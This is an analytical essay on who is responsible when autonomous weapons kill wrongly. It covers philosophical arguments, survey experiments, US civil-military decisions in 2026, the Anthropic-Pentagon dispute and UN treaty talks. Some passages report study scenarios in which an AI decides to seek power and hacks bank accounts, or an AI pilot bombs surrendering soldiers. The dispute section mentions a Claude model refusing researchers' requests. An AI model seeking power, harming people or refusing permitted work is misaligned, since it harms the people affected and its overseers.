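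Sparrow's weapon therefore has enough autonomy to relieve people of responsibility but not enough to be responsible itself. He thinks child soldiers show that this combination is possible, because they make real choices that their commanders don't fully control but are too young to be held responsible for them.

In *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, Robillard (2017) separates arguments of this kind, which object to the weapons in principle, from worries about proliferation or abuse by states. Oimann reports that Robillard says in later work that an autonomous weapon is either a social institution or a genuine agent. If he is right, there is no middle category, and Sparrow would have to explain why a machine belongs with the child and not with the rifle.

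### The commander who accepts the risk

The most common reply is that the third premise is false. On this view, commanders are responsible for what follows because they know that the weapon may go wrong and send it anyway.

Johannes Himmelreich, in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), argues that commanders have the control needed for moral responsibility. For example, a commander who keeps a weapon on the ground prevents every death it would have caused. Sven Nyholm, whose view Oimann discusses, compares a military robot to a child who gardens at a parent's suggestion and under the parent's supervision. The robot does much of the work, but people started the job and can stop it.

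Sparrow accepts that commanders are responsible for the errors of weapons that are merely unpredictable. A commander who orders long-range artillery fire accepts that some shells may land off target, and is responsible if they do. But he argues that autonomy must be more than unpredictability, because armies want more autonomous weapons in the expectation that they will be more reliable. These weapons differ from artillery because they choose their own targets, so a commander who takes all the blame for such a choice is taking the blame for a decision made by someone or something else.

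This answer shows that the commander didn't choose the victims, but the commander may still have done something wrong. Oimann describes Sebastian Köhler's comparison with police dogs and racehorses, which also act in ways their handlers don't fully control. If a handler lets an untrained dog loose in a crowd, the dog chooses whom to bite, but the handler is still to blame. If the handler has taken every reasonable precaution, however, perhaps nobody is to blame for the bite. The comparison therefore supports blaming commanders who take unreasonable risks, but it doesn't establish that someone is to blame in every case.

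Oimann adds that Sparrow and his allies use "responsibility gap" narrowly, to mean that no individual user is morally responsible for the outcome. Showing that an engineer was careless or a commander took a risk may not answer them without an explanation of why that person is responsible for these particular deaths. This is a fair reading of Sparrow, but it makes the gap less alarming, because we often blame drunk drivers for the deaths they cause even though they didn't choose whom to hit.

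### Groups and institutions

Isaac Taylor, in *Who Is Responsible for Killer Robots?* (2021), considers whether groups can be responsible when individuals are not. The reply that they can be denies the fifth premise. For example, an army might have trained its testers badly, split up its records and rushed its approvals, even though no single member did anything terrible.

Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Oimann explains that it differs from a responsibility gap because the group is still responsible, even if it would be unfair to pass that responsibility on to its members. There is some dispute about which groups can bear responsibility. A state or a company can make and revise decisions, but a loose collection of suppliers, laboratories and ministries may not be able to decide anything together.

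Sparrow's article doesn't discuss groups, but his argument about punishment suggests that an army isn't responsible if responsibility requires the capacity to suffer, because an army can't suffer any more than a machine can. In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, Oimann and Tollon connect the whole debate to an older one about how much reactive attitudes (feelings such as resentment and gratitude) matter to responsibility. A widow may want to see remorse, which a ministry can't feel.

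But Sparrow also says relatives are owed an explanation, and an army can give one. Unlike a munition, it can say who approved the weapon, admit that the reasons were bad and change its rules. So the army can meet part of what his first premise requires even though it can't suffer, but it can't satisfy relatives who want somebody to punish.

In Stuart and Kneer's *Guilty Artificial Minds*, 513 people judged an agent that knowingly risked serious harm, and they blamed a person, a group and a robot to a similar degree. The fact that people blame groups is therefore weak evidence that groups are responsible, since the same kind of evidence would show that robots are responsible too.

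Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), goes further and argues that any accountability gap results from a deliberate or negligent institutional choice. He denies the second and third premises because he holds developers responsible for foreseeable design flaws, operators for their judgement in using the weapon, and commanders for authorising its use. States answer for the rules and institutions. He compares the commander to a ship's captain who is asleep when her crew causes a collision. The navy still relieves her of command, because she failed to build a crew that could act responsibly without her.

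The example is better evidence about when captains lose their jobs than about when they are guilty, because a navy may have good reasons to dismiss a captain who did nothing wrong, such as making other captains more careful. Sparrow could also reply that Filler treats AI as a tool, like a rifle, when the argument concerns future machines that act for reasons of their own.

Still, Filler has a good response to those machines too, which is that commanders may not use a system whose behaviour they can't reliably understand in the circumstances. Sparrow agrees that it is wrong to use his imagined aircraft. But then a general who knows this and launches it anyway has done wrong, so there is somebody to blame. Sparrow can say that the general is to blame for the launch but not for the massacre. I doubt the soldiers' families would care much about that distinction, although it might affect how severely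 we should judge the general.

### Taking the blame in advance

Oimann describes another proposal, Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens's blank cheque, under which a suitably informed person volunteers beforehand to answer for whatever a military robot does. Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard call a similar undertaking a "moral gambit". These proposals also deny the third premise, since a commander who has consented can fairly be held responsible.

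Sparrow considers simply assigning responsibility to the commanding officer. He calls this the only possible solution, but says it would risk a grave injustice to officers, who could be punished for things they couldn't control. This is less unfair if officers consent to take responsibility, but their consent may mean little if refusing would end their careers.

A deeper problem is that people can't become guilty by agreeing to be. A mother might sincerely offer to go to prison in place of her son, but she still didn't commit the robbery. Oimann similarly says that such arrangements settle who repairs the harm without showing that anyone is culpable, so victims may still feel resentment with no proper target.

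A signature before launch is still useful evidence of what an officer knew. But the officer is then to blame for going ahead despite knowing about the danger, and the signature only helps to prove it.

### Deaths that are nobody's fault

The remaining reply is to reject the first premise. Wars have always included deaths for which nobody was to blame, yet few people conclude that all war is wrong. Patrick Taylor Smith argues that human soldiers also do things their commanders did not order and could not have anticipated. Kevin Jon Heller makes the legal version of this argument in his point about unpunished soldiers.

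Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, whom Oimann's survey also covers, compare the weapons to bridges. Society decides how strong a bridge must be, and engineers have to meet that standard. If the bridge collapses in ordinary weather, somebody made a mistake. If it collapses in a once-a-century storm that would have been too expensive to build for, perhaps nobody did. Simpson and Müller think an autonomous weapon should have to meet a similar standard of reliability, and that deaths that occur even though the weapon meets it can be accidents.

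Sparrow anticipates some of this. He admits that accidents happen in war and calls them regrettable failures to live up to its principles. A few blameless deaths don't refute him, because he objects to weapons whose nature makes it *typically* impossible to hold anyone responsible. He thinks anti-personnel mines are wrong for the same reason.

But this defence makes Sparrow's argument depend on how often such deaths would happen. If 95 of a weapon's 100 wrongful killings came from skipped tests and careless orders, someone would typically be responsible. Whether a future weapon would be like that depends on how it works and how armies use it. I think this dependence is the most serious weakness in the argument as an objection to autonomous weapons generally. It matters much less for the machine Sparrow describes, whose killings come from its own choices. He says that existing weapons are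 still comparable to other long-range weapons that may go awry.

### Experiments on blaming machines

Sparrow writes that people typically "baulk" at the idea of a morally responsible machine. When researchers ask them, they often don't.

In *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (2021), Kneer and Stuart asked 347 people in the United States about a robot that manages potato fields. The robot knows there is a 20% chance that a new fertiliser will pollute the groundwater, and uses it anyway. Each participant read one of six versions of the story, which combined three types of robot with a harmful or harmless outcome. The simplest robot had concepts such as potatoes and dollars. The second also had the concepts of pollution and human health, and could form hypotheses about what people were thinking. The third had something like emotions as well.

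People blamed the second and third robots considerably more than the first. The type of robot accounted for about 13% of the variation in blame, setting aside the other factors in the design (partial eta squared = 0.131). People tended to blame the farming company less when its robot was more sophisticated, but the effect was small (0.017) and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). The paper's summary says that blame shifts from the user to the robot, which is more than that result can support. The evidence is firmer that people thought it less wrong to use the more sophisticated robots (0.071). That judgment may be fair, because a company that lets a machine with no concept of pollution run its fields has probably been more careless.

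Kneer and Christen tested Sparrow's example on 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany. In their story, a general sends an aircraft to attack a factory, and its pilot bombs surrendering soldiers instead. Some participants, chosen at random, read that the pilot was human, and the others read that it was an AI. All participants rated how responsible the pilot and the general were on scales from 1 to 7.

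People blamed the AI pilot less than the human one, by 0.62 standard deviations in the United States, 0.80 in Japan and 1.22 in Germany, which are moderate to large effects. But Americans and Germans still put the AI's moral responsibility above the midpoint of the scale, and the Japanese average was close to it. People blamed the general more for sending the AI than for sending the human, by between 0.58 and 0.73 standard deviations. This contradicts a passage in the paper's discussion, which says that people partly excuse commanders who work with machines. The average blame for pilot and general together did not differ significantly between the two versions.

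The general who sent the AI still received less blame than the human pilot who dropped the bomb. So replacing the pilot with a machine shifted some blame to the general, but no human received as much as the pilot would have. This might be fair, since a general who didn't order a massacre usually deserves less blame than a pilot who commits one.

One story tested in three rich countries is limited evidence. The participants answered questions online, and the robot in the story decided to kill prisoners, whereas a munition with a broken timer decides nothing. Results also change with the act people are judging. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes a study in which a human drone pilot or an artificial agent had to choose between launching a strike that endangered a child and cancelling it at the risk of a terrorist attack. People blamed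 the human much more for cancelling than for launching, but blamed the artificial agents about equally for both.

### Whether "adversary" works as an excuse

None of these researchers told people that an army had declared its own weapon hostile, so there is no direct test of the fear that the adversary approach lets owners escape blame. The closest is an experiment on a bank robbery by software. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave about 160 British and American participants one of three stories in which an AI hacks bank accounts. They rated blame from 0 to 100:

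| What happens in the story | Blame on the user | Blame on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user tells the AI to make money by hacking | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| The user asks for money and the AI decides to hack | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| The AI decides to seek power, and hacks to get money for it | 49.4 | 73.2 |

People blamed the user much less in the second story than in the first, but we should mostly expect this because only the first user ordered a crime. The comparison between the second and third stories is more useful. The user's blame hardly changed between them, even though an AI that seeks power is much closer to an adversary than one that carries out a request badly. This suggests that once people believe a machine chose the harmful act, making it sound more sinister may not excuse its owner any further.

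I wouldn't put too much weight on this. The story has no army and no official with an interest in shifting the blame. The reported group sizes add up to 162, slightly more than the reported 159 recruits. A small difference between two groups of just over 50 people each doesn't rule out a modest effect.

Other findings make the fear more plausible. In *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (2024), Joo found that people who see a mind in an AI blame it more and, according to Carro and Lagnado, blame the human less. Kneer and Christen cite an experiment by Till Feier and colleagues in which people who delegated a task to a machine escaped punishment more than those who delegated it to a person. Kneer and Christen warn that makers and users could exploit these habits to divert blame from themselves.

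So suggesting that the weapon had a mind and made a decision is probably more dangerous than using the word "adversary". The public has little reason to excuse the army if a minister says "a munition failed to shut down, and we destroyed it". They may have more if the minister says "the system turned on us", even without calling it an enemy.

In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), participants who mentioned the developer or user when explaining their judgements blamed the AI less, although the effect was modest (partial eta squared of 0.06). They chose what to mention, so it isn't clear that reminding people of the developer or user would have the same effect. People may blame a machine and still expect its maker to pay. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) cites a study in which respondents held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines, and expected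 larger payments from the developers.

### Who is to blame for the deaths at the market

Devitt (2022) sets out useful conditions for blaming someone. The person must have understood the situation, been able to intervene, and been free to make the decision. Someone who was badly informed isn't to blame, unless they caused their own ignorance.

The operators don't meet the second condition, because they couldn't reach the munition after the jamming began. They may still feel dreadful. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own, and thought something would be wrong with a driver who felt no worse about it than a bystander. An operator might reasonably want to apologise to the families without having done anything that deserves blame.

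The officials who approved the munition are probably the most to blame, if they read the test record and saw that the munition had not been tested under jamming. They had expert advice and the authority to demand more trials, and they were not under fire. If they didn't read the record, they caused their own ignorance.

The commander is harder to judge. Trusting the official approval was fairly reasonable, but the commander deserves some blame for failing to ask about jamming. A commander who received the written warning and launched anyway deserves considerably more, unless the need was urgent and there was no safer weapon.

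That judgement shouldn't depend much on where the munition landed. Suppose another commander received the same warning and took the same risk for equally poor reasons, but by luck the munition hit an empty field. I think the two behaved equally badly, even though only the first has to face six families.

If the maker told the army about the missing trials, it can cite Sparrow's point that a buyer who knows a weapon's limits takes on the risk. If the maker's engineers hid a fault in the shut-off, they may bear the most blame, and the officials and the commander may bear less because they were deceived.

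Otherwise, finding fault with one of these people doesn't reduce the fault of the others. As Oimann says, there is no fixed amount of responsibility to divide up. People don't always reason this way. When Carro and Lagnado added a careless developer to the story in which the AI decides to hack, participants blamed the user less, although they could have rated everyone as highly blameworthy. A commander could therefore gain sympathy by pointing to trials the maker never ran, even if the commander knew about the omission before launching.

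The army as a whole is also to blame if it kept the test results from the commander. Sparrow's responsibility gap doesn't arise here, because a munition that flies past its time limit when a shut-off fails hasn't chosen anything in his sense. He would presumably treat it like a stray shell.

The strike could have happened without anyone being to blame. Suppose the maker had tested the shut-off thousands of times under jamming and found it extremely reliable, the officials had checked the results, and the commander had picked open country and posted a radar crew. The munition might still have struck the market through a fault that no reasonable test would have found. Even then, the families could demand to know who decided that so small a risk to people like them was acceptable, and what the army hoped to gain by taking it.

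## How political leaders and military bureaucracies divide responsibility

The families' question about who accepted the risk is hard to answer because at least two groups did. Politicians decide whether an army should have autonomous weapons and how much to spend on them. Officers and officials decide whether a particular munition is good enough to use. After a strike like the one on the market, a minister can say that the military approved the munition, a general can say that the government wanted it quickly, and both can say that the software did something nobody ordered.

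### Delegation and its excuses

Political scientists describe political leaders and the military as having a principal-agent relationship, in which a principal delegates work that it can't do itself and can't easily check, as a patient does with a surgeon. Peter Feaver's *Armed Servants* (2003) treats elected civilians as the principals and the military as their agent. In Feaver's terms, the military "works" when it does what civilians want and "shirks" when it follows its own preferences instead. It is more likely to shirk if its preferences differ from the civilians', if civilians monitor it badly, and if it doesn't expect them to punish it.

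Autonomous weapons can make an army less likely to be punished for inadequate testing. Suppose an army skips its jamming trials to save time, and the government looks into testing only after a strike goes wrong. If an ordinary missile goes astray, ministers will probably ask who tested the guidance, but if the weapon is autonomous, officers can say that learning software is unpredictable. If ministers accept this explanation half the time and ask nothing more, the army's risk of punishment halves.

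Politicians may also prefer not to ask about problems such as jamming, so that they can later say truthfully that nobody mentioned them. Christopher Hood argues in *The Blame Game* (2011) that governments divide up decisions partly to avoid blame, for instance by handing a risky decision to an agency.

There is some experimental evidence that delegating a decision can shift the blame for it. In *Shifting the Blame* (2012), Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher had people play a game for real money. One player could split the money equally among four people, choose a split that favoured himself and a second player, or let the second player decide. When the second player picked the unfair split, the other two players mostly punished the second player, although the first had handed over the choice.

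In *Political Accountability and Autonomous Weapons* (2015), James Igoe Walsh describes a survey experiment in which people read about a military operation with a bad outcome and judged who was responsible. He varied whether the operation involved an autonomous weapon. When it did, people still held political and military leaders responsible, but they also gave some responsibility to the weapon's designers and programmers.

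So a minister who blames the software may only lead people to blame the programmers as well. However, Carro and Lagnado found that mentioning a careless developer reduced the blame on an AI's user. The two studies differ in too many ways to show which result would hold after a real strike. It is also easier to blame a leader in a survey than to vote against one, particularly if the leader has repeatedly blamed the machine in public.

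### Either side may want restraint

Either political leaders or military officers can be the more cautious side. In the 1960s, President Lyndon Johnson restricted which targets American aircraft could bomb in North Vietnam, over the objections of his commanders. In early 2003, however, senior American military lawyers objected to harsh interrogation methods that political appointees at the Pentagon favoured.

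In *Choosing Your Battles* (2004), Feaver and Christopher Gelpi compared the opinions of American civilian and military elites. Officers were more reluctant than civilians to use force for aims such as protecting human rights, but they wanted fewer limits on force once a war had started. An army might therefore advise against a war and still want its commanders to be free to use autonomous weapons in it.

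In the United States in 2026, much of the pressure for speed came from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon's top civilian, who issued an AI strategy on 9 January. Invezz's *Anthropic-Pentagon clash raises key question* quotes its claim that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment means how reliably an AI system does what people intend.) The strategy also created a board that can waive requirements not set by law. The military's targeting doctrine shows that it did not simply restrain him. Senators wanted both speed and restraint. Their draft defence bill would write the weapon reviews into law. It would also create a command for robot warfare under a four-star general, according to Novelly (2026), in *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*.

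Feaver argues that elected civilians have a right to be wrong, so officers should give honest advice and then carry out a lawful order even if they think it unwise. On this view, if a general warns that a munition is untested and then obeys a lawful order to field it, the general is responsible for the quality of the warning, and the politician for ignoring it. Dividing responsibility this way requires a written record of the warning.

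### Four American decisions in 2026

The military approved the revised targeting doctrine in April. A spokesperson for the Joint Staff, which supports the country's most senior officer, told Bloomberg in a story carried by NDTV that the doctrine came from a multiyear process that drew on exercises and wargames. The doctrine warns that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas, and calls for clear ethical guidelines without providing them. It also says that the speed of future wars "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

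The Pentagon bypassed the public on this doctrine. The document isn't classified, but outsiders can read only the 2018 version, and Bloomberg's story doesn't mention any consultation with Congress. The staff who wrote the doctrine made commanders responsible for the effects of their attacks, whatever automated tools they use, even though commanders have no control over how much automation the doctrine encourages.

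In June, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to rewrite its directive on autonomous weapons. A president who sets a deadline and leaves the content to the department can take credit for acting urgently and blame the department for the details. Congress has only a modest role. A 2023 law requires the defense secretary to notify the defense committees of changes to the directive within 30 days of making them. If the new directive drops a check and a weapon then fails because that check is missing, whoever signed the directive should answer first, and the president should explain why the rewrite had to be done in three months.

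The third decision was Hegseth's memo at the start of July, which created a single manager for offensive and defensive unmanned systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). Owen West, a former Marine and energy trader, now runs the office with Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL. Both report directly to Hegseth, bypassing the officials who would normally stand between a weapons programme and the secretary. That leaves fewer people to blame each other, but also fewer who might object. If the office buys a bad munition, West, Strasiser and Hegseth have to explain why. Unless the rewritten directive says otherwise, the munition still needs the same approvals as before.

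On 30 September, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* says it would have "service-like authorities", so it could buy equipment and shape careers as well as direct forces. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command, needs Congress* quotes Hegseth's argument that civilian leaders can provide urgency but lasting change "must be anchored in military command structures". *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that the army, navy and other services will each set up a component of the command.

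Senators proposed an autonomous warfare command in June, but a memo of 30 November from West and Strasiser suggests that the Pentagon may not wait for Congress. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials must confer with Congress about the command's powers by 31 December and send Trump their choice of commander by 7 January. The command should begin operating by 1 October 2027. If Congress passes no law, the memo says, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Congress still controls the money. *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reports that the start-up funds depend on a budget bill that may not pass.

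Once the new command exists, its four-star commander will need the Senate's approval, so legislators will be able to question one named officer about autonomous weapons, which is better than having to question several services. But if a regional command, such as the one for the Middle East, fires an autonomous weapon, its general can blame a fault in the weapon, while the new commander can accuse the regional command of misusing it. The new commander would also have helped to buy the weapon and built a career on its success, so shouldn't be the only person to judge whether it is safe.

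### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In another 2026 dispute, Anthropic sought limits on military use of Claude, its family of AI models that process and generate language. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that American defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and that the company won an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

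In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of its model, and in January Hegseth ordered his department to include that term in every AI contract. He argued that the law already limits what the military may do and that a company shouldn't add limits of its own. He accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote in a memo of 2 March that Anthropic had demanded a role in approving operations and might disable or alter its model during one. He later explained that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company for permission to make an exception to one of its limits.

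Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on fully autonomous weapons and surveillance. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that today's AI models are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He accepted that such weapons may one day be critical to national defence, and said the Pentagon had turned down Anthropic's offer of joint research to make the models more reliable. On surveillance, he argued that the law hadn't caught up with what AI can do. A week later, in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that operational decisions belong to the military and that the company's limits concerned broad areas of use. According to *Anthropic vs DoW 6 The Court Rules*, the company's head of policy, Sarah Heck, swore that it had offered to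 add a statement that its licence "does not grant or confer any right to control or veto" lawful operational decisions.

At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree, or he would designate it a supply-chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei called these threats contradictory, since one treats the company as a danger and the other treats its product as essential. On 27 February, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for departments such as the Pentagon to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. On 3 March, he issued formal designations under two laws.

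Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts. A judge in California temporarily blocked the first one in March. On 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The judge found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The law behind this designation concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic was one. The company had no way to alter or shut down a model that the Pentagon was already using. On 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close". The judge also said that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

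The other case went to a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, which refused in April to suspend the second designation and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that this designation came under a broader law, which covers sabotage or unwanted functions introduced by "any person", and that the majority read it as requiring no hostile intent. The majority thought Anthropic's way of training Claude could constrain military operations even if the company never touched the model again. They also found that the government had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public advocacy. The dissenting judge thought this law, too, required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion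 Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

The courts also read some of the same evidence differently. The appeals court gave weight to an incident in which Claude refused some researchers' requests, and to evidence that Anthropic had objected to a possible operation. The California judge noted that the refusals involved a commercial version of Claude at a health agency, and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. She also noted that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that he did not object to the operation.

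A permanent injunction blocks the first designation, but the second remains in force, so the Pentagon can still keep Claude out of its contracts. On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the request was still pending, and *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would grant it.

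The government's best argument, made in the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, is that decisions about the conduct of war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public. Voters can't remove a supplier's chief executive, and an army that relies on a supplier's model in the middle of a war can't easily replace it. Anthropic's best argument is that declining to sell a product for a use the maker thinks unsafe isn't the same as commanding an army, because the customer can buy from someone else. The strength of each argument depends partly on how many other suppliers there are, and Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many.

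Anthropic has put a reliability warning on record, so if a similar model failed in an autonomous weapon, the officials who used it couldn't say that nobody had raised the problem. An "all lawful uses" term also makes it harder for those officials to blame the supplier for a use it had advised against, because they insisted on choosing the uses themselves.

### What legislators learn, and when

Legislators depend on others to tell them what an army is doing. Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz, whose work Malik and colleagues use, distinguish "police patrol" oversight, in which legislators look for problems, from "fire alarm" oversight, in which they wait until somebody complains. Patrols take a lot of time, so legislators tend to prefer alarms. But a complaint about an autonomous weapon may come only after a strike like the one on the market, which killed six people.

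American law already requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees within 48 hours of certain sensitive operations, mainly attempts to kill or capture particular people. It briefs them on offensive cyber operations quarterly. A law passed in 2024 also requires regular reports through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons that the Pentagon approves and deploys. The launch in the test case probably wouldn't trigger the 48-hour rule, because the 40 munitions selected their own targets by type and weren't sent after named people. Congress might therefore learn about the launch later than it would about a raid on one man's house.

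In October 2026, Malik and colleagues proposed a stricter rule. They wrote it for cyber weapons that can begin operations without a person approving each one, but it would suit munitions too. The government would have to notify a committee with access to classified information within 72 hours of authorising an offensive deployment that could affect civilian infrastructure. In the notice, it would describe the intended targets and foreseeable harm, and confirm that officials had established who was deploying the system and who commanded it, and had assessed proportionality. The committee could then privately question the staff who did the review and publish a redacted summary.

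The private questioning is the most important part. A ministry can easily produce a reassuring one-page notice, but an official will find it harder to keep up a false story when a legislator asks which test reports the official read. This is a reasonable guess about how officials behave, but according to the proposal, there is no known direct test of it.

Governments will object that notices could leak. The proposal partly addresses this by keeping the underlying evidence out of the notice, but a list of intended targets would still be useful to an enemy. An executive might also avoid the duty by never formally completing the review that triggers it. Malik and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and want the law to tie the duty to the authorisation instead.

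Another objection is that war moves too quickly for notification. The notice is due after the authorisation, so it doesn't delay anyone, but it also can't prevent much. In the test case, a committee notified three days later would be 71 hours too late to stop the munition. A brigade that launched munitions ten times a day would also send about 300 notices a month, which nobody would read. For munitions, it would make more sense to notify legislators when officials approve a new type, waive a review, or first allow a type's use against an enemy with jammers. Legislators would then have weeks to ask about the missing trials.

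Few legislatures could lawfully receive the notices. Malik and colleagues compared oversight bodies in six democracies and concluded that existing law would allow at most the American intelligence committees to receive them, and only for operations run under intelligence powers. Several of the other bodies have good access to secrets, but the laws granting that access exclude current operations. The comparison relies on the researchers' own reading of the statutes, and specialists might disagree, particularly about Germany. Malik and colleagues suggest starting from Canada's rule, under which a minister can block a review of a current operation if the review would do harm, but must give reasons and lift the block when the operation ends.

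### Britain's minister in the Commons

It is easier to find somebody to question in Britain, because the defence secretary sits in Parliament and regularly takes questions there. On 7 September 2015, the prime minister, David Cameron, told the House of Commons that a Royal Air Force drone had killed Reyaad Khan, a British member of Islamic State, in Syria 17 days earlier. Cameron said the defence secretary had authorised the strike and the attorney general had found a legal basis for it. Parliament had not approved military action in Syria, so members heard about the decision only after the strike, but they were told which minister had made it.

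Legislators had more trouble finding out why the strike took place. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee investigated the intelligence behind it and complained in 2017 that the government had withheld important documents that ministers had seen. As Malik and colleagues point out, a 2013 law also normally bars the committee from examining an operation until the prime minister agrees that it is over. This gives the prime minister a say in when legislators can start investigating.

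The test case would more naturally go to the Commons Defence Committee, which has no statutory right to secret papers. A British defence secretary would have to explain the six deaths to the Commons within days, but might say little beyond promising an inquiry. An American secretary can avoid Congress for longer, but faces committees with large staffs and the power to issue subpoenas. In *Proceed with Caution* (2023), a House of Lords committee on AI in weapons argued that Parliament needs enough information to anticipate problems, not just react to them. Neither country's legislature reliably gets that much information.

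### Who would explain the market

If the army in the test case is American, the official who should appear first is the defense secretary, who has authority over both the people who approved the munition and the people who launched it. Most other witnesses can say that the mistake happened in somebody else's office. Who should sit beside the secretary depends on what went wrong:

| What went wrong | Who should explain it | The likely excuse |
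|---|---|---|
| Officials approved the munition without jamming trials | The two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs who approved fielding | Commanders needed it urgently |
| Somebody waived the reviews | The deputy secretary | The directive allows it |
| The buying office accepted an update that broke the shut-off | The manager for unmanned systems | The maker didn't disclose the change |
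| The brigade loaded the wrong time limit | The general in charge of the regional command | A technician made a mistake |
| The shut-off failed despite proper tests | The secretary | No reasonable test would have found the fault |

The brigade commander should answer to an investigator or a court. Congress needs to hear from people who can change how the department approves weapons, so the commander wouldn't be its best witness. Calling only the commander would also benefit everyone above that rank, because they wouldn't have to testify.

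Congress can compel witnesses to attend, but a committee's majority usually decides whether to do so. The senators who demanded the full findings on the Minab school strike, for example, were in the minority. If the president's party controls the committees, the secretary may never have to give a proper answer about the market.

A committee that does get the secretary to appear would do better to start with who decided that the army could launch without jamming trials, and what that person knew at the time. If it first asks why the munition kept flying, the answer is likely to be about timers and radio links, and the secretary can pass the question to an engineer.

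## Negotiating international rules

A congressional committee can change how its own country's army approves weapons, but the next munition to hit a market may belong to another country. States have looked for common rules mainly through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Its detailed limits are in separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, and an agreement on autonomous weapons could become another.

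### How one state can block the rest

The CCW's members created a group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons in 2016. Any member state can take part, and the experts speak for their governments. The chair drafts a text, delegations debate it, and the group reports to a meeting of all the members. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists only ten days of formal sessions for 2026.

The group and the members both decide by consensus, so a proposal fails if a single state objects. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) names India, Israel, Russia and the United States as the main states that have used this rule to block treaty negotiations. A state may want to stop a treaty it never intends to join. A protocol binds only the states that join it, but it could still embarrass an army that uses the weapons and make that army's allies reluctant to help.

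States can also veto an agreement because it is too weak. In 2011, the United States supported a CCW protocol on cluster munitions, but some 50 states rejected it because it would have permitted many weapons that most of them had already banned in a separate treaty. The CCW's members did agree by consensus in 1995 to ban lasers designed to blind people permanently, and the United States, Russia and China have all joined that protocol. However, few armies had built their plans around blinding lasers, whereas several are now building theirs around autonomous weapons.

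In 2019 the experts agreed on 11 guiding principles, one of which is that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot be transferred to machines. An army that accepts this can't tell the six families that only the munition is to blame. But the principle doesn't specify which human is responsible, or what that person owes the families.

### What the experts agreed in September 2026

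On 4 September 2026 the group adopted a final report containing elements of a possible instrument. These elements don't bind anyone. They grew out of several drafts, and the one from December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), is a useful starting point because the later changes show what states were unwilling to accept. (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapon systems.)

On human control, the December draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed measures that states should take. They should:

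- keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses whether its use is legal
- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks
- prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention
- make sure that people can deactivate it in time "and/or" that it can destroy or disable itself.

By September, the phrase had become "control and human judgment". Israel had argued that the old wording suggested continuous human control of the weapon, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an unofficial transcript of the final session. In Israel's view, people can exercise judgment when they design a weapon, set its limits and decide to activate it. Singapore objected to a proposal that people should be able to act on their judgment throughout an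 operation, noting that an air-defence system may have only seconds to respond.

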